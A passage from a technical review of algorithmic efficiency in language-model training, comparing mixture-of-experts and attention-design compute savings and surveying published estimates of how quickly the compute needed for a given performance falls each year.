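where N is the total number of parameters. This is the formula of Hoffmann's group with a parameter penalty that shrinks as experts get smaller. By this fit, a mixture trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as much, and the saving passes 40 times beyond 10^25 FLOP.

These multipliers depend heavily on the fitted curves, because with the values for dense models, a 20-fold compute saving corresponds to only a 17% lower excess loss. The figure for 10^25 FLOP is also a long extrapolation, since the largest mixture was trained with less than 10^20 FLOP. It had 3.7 billion parameters in total, but only a small share were active, and it saw at most 130 billion tokens.

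Tian's group, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters and usually found compute savings of less than 10 times. They gave several reasons why their results differed from those of Krajewski's group, including a less sparse base design and tuning the learning rate and batch size for each compute budget, where Krajewski's group had used the same settings throughout. They predicted a saving of more than 7 times for Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and tested this against a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, and the dense model used about 7 times the compute. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 nats or less, and the mixture averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. A gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to roughly a tenth of the compute, so it changes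 the estimated saving little. However, the test covered only one pair of models, both trained well past the length that minimises compute.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares mixture and dense models with the same total parameters and the same training compute. This is a harder test for the mixture, which usually has many more parameters than the dense model and uses its compute to train on more text. At 2 billion parameters, the mixture did best with 20% of them active. It beat the dense model but fell slightly short of a second dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. If the dense loss falls smoothly between those two points, a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match the mixture. The mixture also needed 4.6 times as much text as the dense model.

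At 7 billion parameters, the mixture outscored a dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks, mostly by a point or two. The mixture had trained on more distinct text, and when the team removed that advantage by training the mixture repeatedly on the dense model's data, it led on only four. It still had a lower loss than a dense model trained with equal compute, so the loss results are firmer evidence than the benchmark scores.

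DeepSeek's designs fall between these results. DeepSeekMoE, from 2024, combined many small experts with shared ones, as Tian's group also did. It had 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion trained on the same amount of text, a saving of 2.5 times. More recently, *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* compared a new design called NESTOR with both mixtures and dense transformers. At its largest scale, about a billion active parameters, the dense model needed 4.1 times NESTOR's compute and the ordinary mixture needed 1.22 times, so the mixture's saving over the dense model was about 3.4 times.

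| Test | Parameters active | Compute multiplier over the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues, against T5-Base | 6% | 7 (time) |
| Fedus and colleagues, against T5-Large | 3% | 3.4 (FLOP), 2.1 (time) |
| Krajewski and colleagues, at 10^20 FLOP | 2% | 20 (fitted) |
| Tian and colleagues | 5% | 7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 18% | 2.5 |
| Li and colleagues, equal total parameters | 20% | 1.4 |
| NESTOR's mixture baseline | 18% | 3.4 |

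### Why most estimates are near 2 to 3

Overall estimates of the design's contribution are lower than the highest figures in the table. Gundlach's group credits it with a factor of about 2 in its breakdown of past progress. A February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, starts from the same figure and raises it to perhaps 3 to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Its author has no experience training language models, so the post's reasoning is useful but its estimate is weak evidence.

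Much of the variation in savings comes from how sparse the mixtures are. The three tests with 18 to 20% of parameters active gave savings of 1.4x to 3.4x, and the highest figures come from models with 2 to 6% active. At 10^22 FLOP, the formula fitted by Tian's group similarly gives a saving of about 7x for a mixture that uses 3.1% of each expert layer and about 3x for one that uses 12.5%.

Sparser models save more FLOP but take up more memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. All the experts must be held in the chips' memory whether or not a token uses them, and Li's group points out that moving them in and out limits the speed of the finished model. The two groups disagree about the best design because only Li's group limited the total number of parameters, and therefore the memory. Tian's group fixed the operations per token and let the total grow, and the sparsest model was always best.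 With the total fixed, Li's group found that an active share of 20% was best at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They suspect that below 10%, too few parameters are active to store knowledge well. However, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted more than 280 runs in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* and concluded that a mixture of experts can be more memory-efficient than a dense model.

Chips also run mixtures less efficiently, because uneven loads and communication between experts keep the chips further below their peak speed. Li's group included the dense model with nearly double the compute for this reason. The same inefficiency can shrink a 3- or 4-fold saving in FLOP to a 2-fold saving in training time, as it did for the Switch Transformer.

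An estimated saving of 2 to 3 times may be too low for the sparsest recent models. The mixture layers in Microsoft AI's model use 8 of 512 experts, a far smaller share than in the designs behind the lower estimates. They should save more FLOP according to the formula from Tian's group, if the developer has enough memory and can keep the chips busy.

### Whether the saving grows with scale

The first large study of the question suggested that the saving disappears as models grow. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues trained mixtures and dense models of many sizes on the same 130 billion tokens and concluded that dense models would perform better beyond a certain size, which Krajewski's group puts at about a trillion parameters. The result comes from fixing the amount of text. Each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens, so a mixture learns more slowly at first and needs longer training.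 If the model grows and the text does not, both designs end up undertrained, the mixture more severely.

When later groups adjusted the amount of text to the budget, the saving grew with scale. Krajewski's fitted values imply scaling exponents of about 0.065 for mixtures and 0.063 for dense models. That difference is too small for a confident forecast over five orders of magnitude, and part of the predicted growth comes from using smaller experts in larger models. Tian's group measured the trend more directly. By their formula, the saving rises with each tenfold increase in compute by about 26% for a mixture that uses 3.1% of each expert layer, and by about 16% for one that uses 12.5%. They fitted the trend on budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the Ling-mini-beta training run confirmed it at a budget more than ten times larger, beyond which the trend is extrapolated.

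In tests over a hundredfold range of compute, the dense transformer needed 3.1 to 4.1 times as much compute as NESTOR, with the highest ratio at the largest scale. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that sparser mixtures of experts reach a lower loss at each of five budgets, although, according to its title, the best design per FLOP is not the best for a real cluster of chips.

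When mixture-of-experts models are trained on enough text, the evidence best fits a saving that grows slowly, and there is little support for one that shrinks. In 2026, researchers reported larger changes in the scaling exponent for some mixture-of-experts models that apply the same layers repeatedly.

### What attention costs in operations

Experts replace only the feed-forward layers, and attention takes a growing share of the compute as texts get longer. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* gives the operations per token for one layer of a dense transformer whose vectors have length D, processing a text of S tokens:

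- 8D² to compute the queries, keys and values and to combine the results
- 24D² for a gated feed-forward layer with fourfold expansion
- 2SD to compare the token with earlier ones and average their values

Only the last term grows with the length of the text, and it is S/(16D) times the sum of the other two. The table applies this ratio to a model with D = 4,096. The last column gives the saving if seven of every eight layers could skip the comparisons without adding other operations, which is the most a hybrid of that kind could save by doing fewer operations.

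| Tokens in the text | Share of operations spent on comparisons | Largest saving with 7 of 8 layers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6% | 1.05 |
| 32,768 | 33% | 1.4 |
| 131,072 | 67% | 2.4 |
| 1,048,576 | 94% | 5.7 |

Developers do much of their pretraining on short texts. The NESTOR models trained on 4,096 tokens per text, and Ling-mini-beta supports 8,000. At such lengths, reducing the compute spent comparing tokens can save only a few percent of training compute. Developers usually extend a model to long texts in a separate, much shorter stage. The largest NESTOR-scale models were trained on 50 billion tokens in pretraining and half a billion in the extension stage, so even at 64,000 tokens per text that stage took only 3 to 4% as much compute as pretraining.

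The common formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which can reverse a result. By that formula, NESTOR uses 4 to 8% more operations per token than its baselines, but it uses 1 to 2% fewer when all operations are counted.

### Changes that save memory or time

An attention layer runs several comparisons in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. When a trained model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the key–value cache, grows with every token.

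The size of the cache can be worked out for the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model that Tian's group trained, which has 28 layers and 32 heads. If every head kept its own keys and values at two bytes per number, a text of 131,072 tokens would take up 60 gigabytes, five times as much as the model's parameters. Three designs reduce this:

- Multi-query attention, from 2019, gives all heads one shared set of keys and values, which would shrink the cache to about 2 gigabytes. It also makes the model somewhat worse.
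- Grouped-query attention shares a set among a few heads. The dense model uses eight sets for its 32 heads, so its cache takes 15 gigabytes.
- Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer and expands it into keys and values for all heads when the model needs them.

The effect on training compute is small. When every four heads share one set of keys and values, the layer described above does about 9% fewer operations on short texts, because it computes fewer keys and values but makes the same number of comparisons. During pretraining the model processes whole texts at once and does not need the cache, so most of the benefit comes when the model generates text.

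FlashAttention, from 2022, saves running time. A straightforward program computes the full table of attention weights, with one entry for every pair of tokens, writes it to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. For 4,096 tokens the table has almost 17 million entries per head, and the chip can spend more time moving them than calculating. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The output is identical and the amount of arithmetic is nearly unchanged. According to the 2026 blog post, the original version made some training set-ups three times faster and sped up others by less.

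### Sparse attention and hybrids

Sparse attention removes operations because each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses a fixed window of recent tokens. Other versions group similar tokens or select the most relevant ones for each query, as DeepSeek's does. All of them aim to approximate full attention, and their FLOP savings, which follow the table above, are large only for long texts.

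NESTOR extends routing to attention. A router sends each token to some of eight columns, each with its own attention and experts, and the token attends only to earlier tokens in the same columns. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model needed 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute to match it. The fitted exponents of the two designs agree to three digits, so the saving is nearly constant across scales. The saving probably doesn't come only from skipping comparisons between tokens, since the compared models used almost the same number of operations. The advantage grows at longer text lengths because NESTOR can process more tokens with the same compute.

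Linear attention avoids comparing pairs of tokens. Like an LSTM, it summarises the text so far in a state of fixed size, so the cost per token does not grow with the length of the text. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Complex KDA*, write the update as

H_i = A(x_i)H_{i−1} + B(x_i)

where H is the state and the new token x determines both what the network keeps (A) and what it adds (B). The update is linear in H, which lets a chip combine many steps and process a stretch of text in parallel, something an LSTM cannot do. State-space layers such as Mamba use a simple A that fades each part of the state separately. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also erases what the state holds under the current token's key before writing the new value, and it lets each part of the state fade at its own rate.

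Linear attention is limited by its fixed-size state as much as an LSTM is. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention nearly matches full attention on most tasks but is worse at retrieving specific information. Loss can hide this weakness because it averages over all tokens, so a multiplier based on loss alone would overstate how good a purely linear model is.

Most developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. The models in *Every Attention Matters* place one full layer after every four or seven linear ones. In the paper's fitted curves of loss against FLOP, the hybrids beat pure full attention throughout, and the version with seven linear layers did well at high budgets. Siems's group found that Kimi Delta Attention and their own variant of it both beat transformers at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They held model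 size and text constant, so the result is evidence of better learning but does not give a compute multiplier. On short texts, the token comparisons that linear layers avoid account for only a few percent of the operations, so any larger gain in these tests must come from the linear layers learning more from each operation.

Full attention still seems necessary for some tasks. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that adding linear-attention layers to a few full-attention layers brings only marginal gains, even when the number of linear layers grows exponentially. The theorem concerns what networks can compute in principle, and a real model trained on ordinary text may rarely meet the hard cases. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) presents hybrids as a way to make inference (running a finished model) more efficient while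 preserving long-text retrieval, so any saving in training compute would be a side benefit.

### Saving operations and making larger runs possible

A compute multiplier counted in FLOP leaves out the gains from FlashAttention and most of the gains from a smaller cache. Yet without such changes, developers could not have trained and run models on long texts at a reasonable cost. The blog post divides these changes into those that make long texts practical and those that optimize for particular hardware, and argues that neither kind fits an estimate of steady yearly savings.

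The post's argument about optimizations concerns utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of peak and then buys many more. Communication delays cut utilization to 40%, and engineers work until it is back at 60%. They have made the larger cluster 1.5 times more productive, but from the outside the developer just has more chips running at the same 60%. Anyone who counts the factor of 1.5 as algorithmic progress, and also counts the extra chips at 60% as growth in compute, has counted the same gain twice. These gains are also limited because utilization cannot exceed 100%. The post accepts that they can be large compared with a careless first implementation, perhaps a factor of 20, but argues that they cannot multiply year after year.

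One consistent way to count gains from better hardware utilization is to keep to one definition of compute. If compute means operations actually performed, its growth already includes these gains. If it means the chips' peak capacity, the gains count as software improvements and must be left out of the growth in compute. A fall in training time on fixed hardware can then be expressed as a number, such as the factor of 3 for FlashAttention, though the figure holds only for that hardware and text length.

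The savings are harder to quantify for longer texts, because the old design may not fit in memory. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the 6.1-billion-parameter model with separate keys and values for every head has just enough room for its parameters and the cache for one text of 131,072 tokens. Grouped-query attention makes room for four such texts. At a million tokens, the cache takes about 480 gigabytes with separate keys and values and 120 with grouped-query attention, so neither fits on the chip, while multi-query attention needs only 15. On a single chip, the advantage is small for a short text and fourfold for a longer one, and it has no finite value once the old design no longer fits. Spreading the cache over several chips gives a finite ratio, but it depends on the hardware and the length of the texts. The post's author considered these changes very important but found no source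 that measured their contribution.

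## 2020 to early 2025: estimates of a steady exponential

The savings described so far come from single design changes, which their inventors measured against different baselines and at different scales. From 2020 on, researchers also tried to estimate the combined effect of all changes. They usually expressed it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. Central estimates of this factor run from less than 2 to about 60.

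### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

The first widely cited rate came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counted the training operations that later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, trained the later networks from public code, mostly with the suggested settings.

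By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. The compute needed halved about every 16 months over the seven years, or fell by a factor of 1.68 a year. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have made training 11 times cheaper.

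| Record holder | Year | Saving over AlexNet | Saving over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

In the table, the first change saved the most compute. Later changes saved less but came closer together, so the total saving per year did not clearly fall. Five data points are too few to settle whether savings are shrinking per change or per year.

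The measurement also depends on details of training. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden drops often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had nearly finished learning after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown credited the gains to sparser connections, normalization, residual connections, architecture search and better-chosen network sizes, but they ran only a few ablations and otherwise relied on the claims of each network's inventors.

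"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) also made a rough comparison for translation. The 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent network with 61 times less compute, which implies that the compute needed halved every six months. That is much faster than the rate for image recognition, but it rests on two models, and the transformer was the largest architectural change of the decade.

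Hernandez and Brown then combined their trend with the growth in training compute. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and networks were 25 times more efficient by 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". They thought this was probably too low, because their method can only count savings on tasks that older systems could already do. When a new method makes a task possible for the first time, nobody observes how much compute the old method would have needed, and that amount could be enormous. They suggested estimating it by extending the old method's scaling law, as later studies of language models did.

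### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers needed a common unit to compare improvements that raise scores on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. The paper applied this measure to techniques that developers add after the main training run, such as giving a model tools or prompting it to reason step by step. For example, the developers of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, used about 0.1% of its original training compute to teach it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, so its gain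 on those tests was more than 20. It had no gain on translation. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5 on some benchmark, and several had gains above 20.

These are not savings from design, and some of the techniques make the finished model 100 times more expensive to run. But the results show how unstable the unit becomes when applied to benchmark scores. The team took its figures from other people's papers and could often establish only a lower bound. When it extrapolated from a few scores instead, it estimated that one combination of techniques had a gain of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another. The team considered some of these values implausible and warned that a high gain may just mean that more training compute barely helps on that benchmark.

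### Fitting a trend to 231 language models

Epoch AI's researchers fitted a single formula to many models at once, because few models reach exactly the same performance and comparing matched pairs would leave out most of the evidence. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu first did this in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, for about a hundred computer vision models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, with an uncertainty interval of 4 to 25 months.

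Anson Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues then applied the method to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. A little under half were transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks. They measured performance by loss on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called Penn Treebank.

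The team started from the scaling law of Hoffmann's group and added time to it:

L = a/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + b/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats better methods as if they gave the model more parameters and more text than it has, by factors that grow at constant rates g_N and g_D. The team left out the floor E because the data were not sufficient to estimate it. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

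The fitted values were α = 0.068 and β = 0.040, with g_N about 0.06 and g_D about 0.90. With these values, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.6 a year, halving every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with 95% of the results between 4.5 and 14.3. The widely quoted "every 8 months", with an interval of 5 to 14, comes from these resampled results.

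That interval covers the uncertainty within one version of the formula. The team also tried about 90 variants and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Pooled results from the ten best had a median of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. For the version published at NeurIPS, the team revised the preferred estimate to 6.1 months. It kept the headline figure of about 8 months but widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months. The compute needed would fall by a factor of 64 a year if it halved every 2 months, and by a factor of 1.5 a year if it halved every 22 months.

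By extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, the team calculated that better methods had improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This is the study's best-known figure, and over nine years it is sensitive to small changes in the rate. It implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months. A halving time of exactly 8 months would give about 12,000, and the ends of the original interval, 14 and 5 months, would give roughly 200 and 3 million.

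Ho and his colleagues called the extrapolation naive and pointed out that no model in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. They also warned that some changes might save compute only at large scale. Gundlach's group later attributed most of the total to a few such changes.

Ho's team also ran a simpler check, looking for later models that matched the loss of a particular older model with less compute. In the published paper, the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one reference model and every 16.6 months for another, both slower than the headline rate but within its interval. The preprint had used three reference models, two of which gave halving times of 6 to 7 months. The team preferred the formula because the results of this check depend heavily on which older model researchers pick.

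### The transformer's share and the falling share of algorithms

Ho's team measured the transformer's contribution by adding a term to the formula that let transformers have a proportionally lower loss than other models of the same size, date and amount of text. The fitted difference was 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute in this fit, that difference is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 9.6 for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The preprint's estimate was 7.2. On a logarithmic scale, either figure is a fifth to a quarter of the 22,000, or almost two years of progress at the average rate. Epoch AI estimated that the corrected split between parameters and text introduced by Hoffmann's group was worth another 8 to 16 months.

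The multiplier of 9.6 comes from comparing models that different people trained on different text, and very few of those models used close to 10^25 FLOP. The comparison also does not control for context length, and long contexts tend to favour transformers. Training both designs under the same conditions would give better evidence.

The team then asked how much of the total improvement came from better methods and how much from larger models and more text. The formula is not additive, so the answer depends on the order in which one adds the factors. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%. The share of algorithms was lower for later models:

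| From | To | Share of the improvement from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 44% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 24% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 7% |

Ho and his colleagues attribute the falling share to faster growth in compute, since developers began scaling up language models much more quickly around 2018. The share could therefore have fallen without algorithmic progress slowing.

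The team had some evidence for this reading. The formula assumes a constant rate, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether progress slowed. To test this, they let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year and repeated the fit for each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was always higher after the cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and no sign of a slowdown. But the test had little statistical power and would probably have missed a moderate change in either direction.

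The result may also reflect more than design, because the formula cannot distinguish better use of text from better text. Nearly all of the estimated improvement was in g_D, the rate at which models come to need fewer tokens, and data quality could explain part of it. In 2026, Ho added that small adjustments to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters, although the combined rate was more stable.

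### Multipliers reported from inside a laboratory

Ho's team worked from published models, but the largest developers keep many of their methods secret. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is one of the few public accounts of progress inside such a company. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and very occasionally about 10.

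Amodei recalled a 2020 paper that put the improvement at about 1.68x a year, the same rate Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers. He suggested that progress had since sped up a lot and guessed that the rate was now "maybe ~4x/year". If the savings from different changes multiply without overlapping, a 4x rate requires about eight 1.2x changes a year, two 2x changes a year, or one 10x change every 20 months.

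Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures, because Amodei did not list the changes, the scale at which the company had tested them or the baselines. It is also unclear what the factor of 4 includes. His list of things that shift the curve covers changes to the architecture and ways of running a model more efficiently on its chips, and he noted that new hardware has the same effect. The 4 may include gains from hardware and efficiency, which the 1.68 appears to leave out.

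Amodei wrote the essay to argue that DeepSeek's new model, which was strong and which the company said had cost about $6 million to train, did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. A steep cost trend supported his argument. If costs were falling fourfold a year and DeepSeek's model was about a factor of 2 behind the leading American ones, it would have been normal for it to cost an eighth as much as they did.

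*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contains the most detailed criticism of Amodei's figure. At 4 times a year, seven years of work on transformers would have made training 16,000 times more efficient, which the author finds implausible. The post suggests that Amodei's rate includes gains in chip utilization, which would then be counted twice, as better methods and as growth in compute. The author remains confused about what Amodei meant. The rate may also apply only to the most recent years, which would make the seven-year total smaller.

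The post also argues that the estimates don't support each other just because they are close. Epoch AI's rate of about 3 times a year is a statistical estimate for published models, while Amodei's rate of 4 is a guess about private ones. Gundlach's group had obtained 3 from the falling price of using open models, which concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. The agreement between the estimates could easily be a coincidence.

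### Whether better-funded developers also have better methods

The formula used by Ho's team assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that the estimated rate can be badly wrong if the quality of methods varies between developers and is correlated with the size of their training runs.

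Whitfill simplified the formula by treating the model as very large and the loss floor as zero, so that only the amount of text D matters. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln b − β ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

where ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the statistical fit leaves it out. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly fall in loss divided by the effect of more text.

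If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the fit attributes it all to the text. It then overestimates β and attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time, so progress looks slower than it was. If developers with better methods use less text, progress looks faster than it was. Whitfill proved that, under mild conditions, the bias in estimated progress always has the opposite sign to the correlation between D and ε.

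The correlation could be positive, because a well-funded company can afford both large datasets and good researchers, or negative, because a company with better methods may not need as much text to beat its rivals. Whitfill simulated data using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho's study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5, the fit gave a rate of 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%. These numbers depend on how much methods differ between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

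A replication of the Hoffmann group's work found a β of about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay the same and only the amount of text changes. Ho's team estimated 0.040, about a ninth of that. If selection bias explains the gap, developers with better methods used less text, and the rate of progress is overstated by a factor of about nine.

The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not the yearly multiplier, so it would lower g_D from 0.90 to about 0.10. The text a model needs would then fall by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 2.5. With the parameter term unchanged, the compute needed for a given loss would halve about every four years instead of every eight or nine months.

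Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, and there are other explanations for the gap. Ho's team noted that about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where the published scaling laws have slopes so similar that they are hard to tell apart. Their fit also combined recurrent networks, transformers and other designs, while the experiments varied the size of one design. The original fit by Hoffmann's group gave a β of 0.28, which would reduce the factor to seven. The ninefold overstatement is therefore possible but unproven, and if large budgets and good methods go together, the true rate is higher than the estimate.

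The same problem affects nearly every estimate based on published models, because developers choose how much compute to spend after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill recommended experiments that vary the methods and the compute independently.

### Estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho found that the available estimates ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. The review covered the 2024 study and three from 2025, by Scher, by Ho and colleagues, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a high estimate.

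| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Re-trained image classifiers | 1.68 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to loss | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Fitted formula | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Amodei | Guess from inside a laboratory | 4 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Fitted formula | 6 | 2 to 50 |
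| Scher (2025) | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 | 2 to 200 (around a best guess of 20) |
| MIRI | Lines through the most efficient models | 60 | none given |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The 2024 study covers only the main training run, while the three from 2025 also include some of the gains from later training. The highest figures come from choosing a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fitting a line through them. Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month for a year, the total would be a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

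Estimates also depend on how progress is defined. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares two ways of measuring the improvement between 2020 and 2024: how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the best model of 2024, and how much less compute the 2024 methods need to match the best model of 2020. The two agree if every saving is the same at every scale. If savings grow with compute, the first is larger, because it compares the methods at a higher level of performance. MIRI measured how quickly later models catch up with an earlier model's performance, which is closer to the second.

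Ho's review concluded that the evidence was poor, but that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was probably falling severalfold a year, since different approaches supported this. Its best guess was a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, for all training including the later stages. An independent check gave a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute to train as GPT-3 and scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold fall each year.

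Ho also tested the best guess, a tenfold gain per year, against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. But DeepSeek-V3 is still a transformer, with a mixture of experts and different versions of attention and position encoding, and Ho doubted that these changes could explain so large a gain. The review's two possible explanations were better training data and a few design changes whose savings had grown with scale.

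## 2025: ablations, and savings that grow with scale

In 2025, two research groups looked for the source of these gains by training small models with and without particular changes. Both concluded that a few changes account for most of the progress since 2012, and that these changes save more compute in larger training runs. If they are right, much of the steady yearly improvement measured in earlier estimates came from growing compute budgets.

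### Changes that pay off only at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether limits on access to advanced chips would stop developers from improving their models. They sorted design changes into compute-independent (scale-invariant) and compute-dependent (scale-dependent) ones. Compute-independent changes help developers with few chips as much as those with many.

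The team first estimated multipliers from published papers. It put the transformer at 20 to 50, mixture of experts at 7 to 11 and sparse attention at 5 to 7, and classed all three as compute-dependent. It classed rotary position encoding and layer normalization as compute-independent and put each at about 1.7. These estimates are rough. The 20 for the transformer comes from the 2017 comparison with an ensemble rather than a single network. The 11 for mixture of experts is the ratio of GPU hours for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which also differ in training text, chips and much else.

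The team then ran its own tests in nanoGPT, a compact public program for training models like GPT-2. It trained a model with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million, each for 50,000 steps, and added one change at a time. The multiplier is the baseline's 50,000 steps divided by the steps the changed model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, the team compared the two models at the changed model's best loss.

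| Change | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The three compute-independent changes lost about half of their combined multiplier when the model doubled in size, although the label implies that the multiplier should not depend on scale. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the full-size nanoGPT model needs to converge, so the test compares models early in training, and the larger one was probably further from convergence.

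Multi-query and sparse attention harmed the smaller model and, according to their multipliers, came close to breaking even in the larger one. Those larger-model multipliers look like errors, because both designs ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), and a design that does so in the same number of steps should have a multiplier of at least 1. If they are errors, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly helpful, which supports the team's classification better than its own table does. But this comparison covers only models of 50 and 110 million parameters, and the claim that compute-dependent changes save 10 or 50 times as much compute at scale rests on the literature estimates.

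In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a co-author of the study, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent changes. According to the essay, Tom Davidson, who had helped define the compute-equivalent gain, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now approach the size of the largest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to reveal a compute-dependent saving.

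### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tested whether the savings depend on scale over a much wider range of compute. They also ran ablations, in which they reverted one component of a modern design to an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed.

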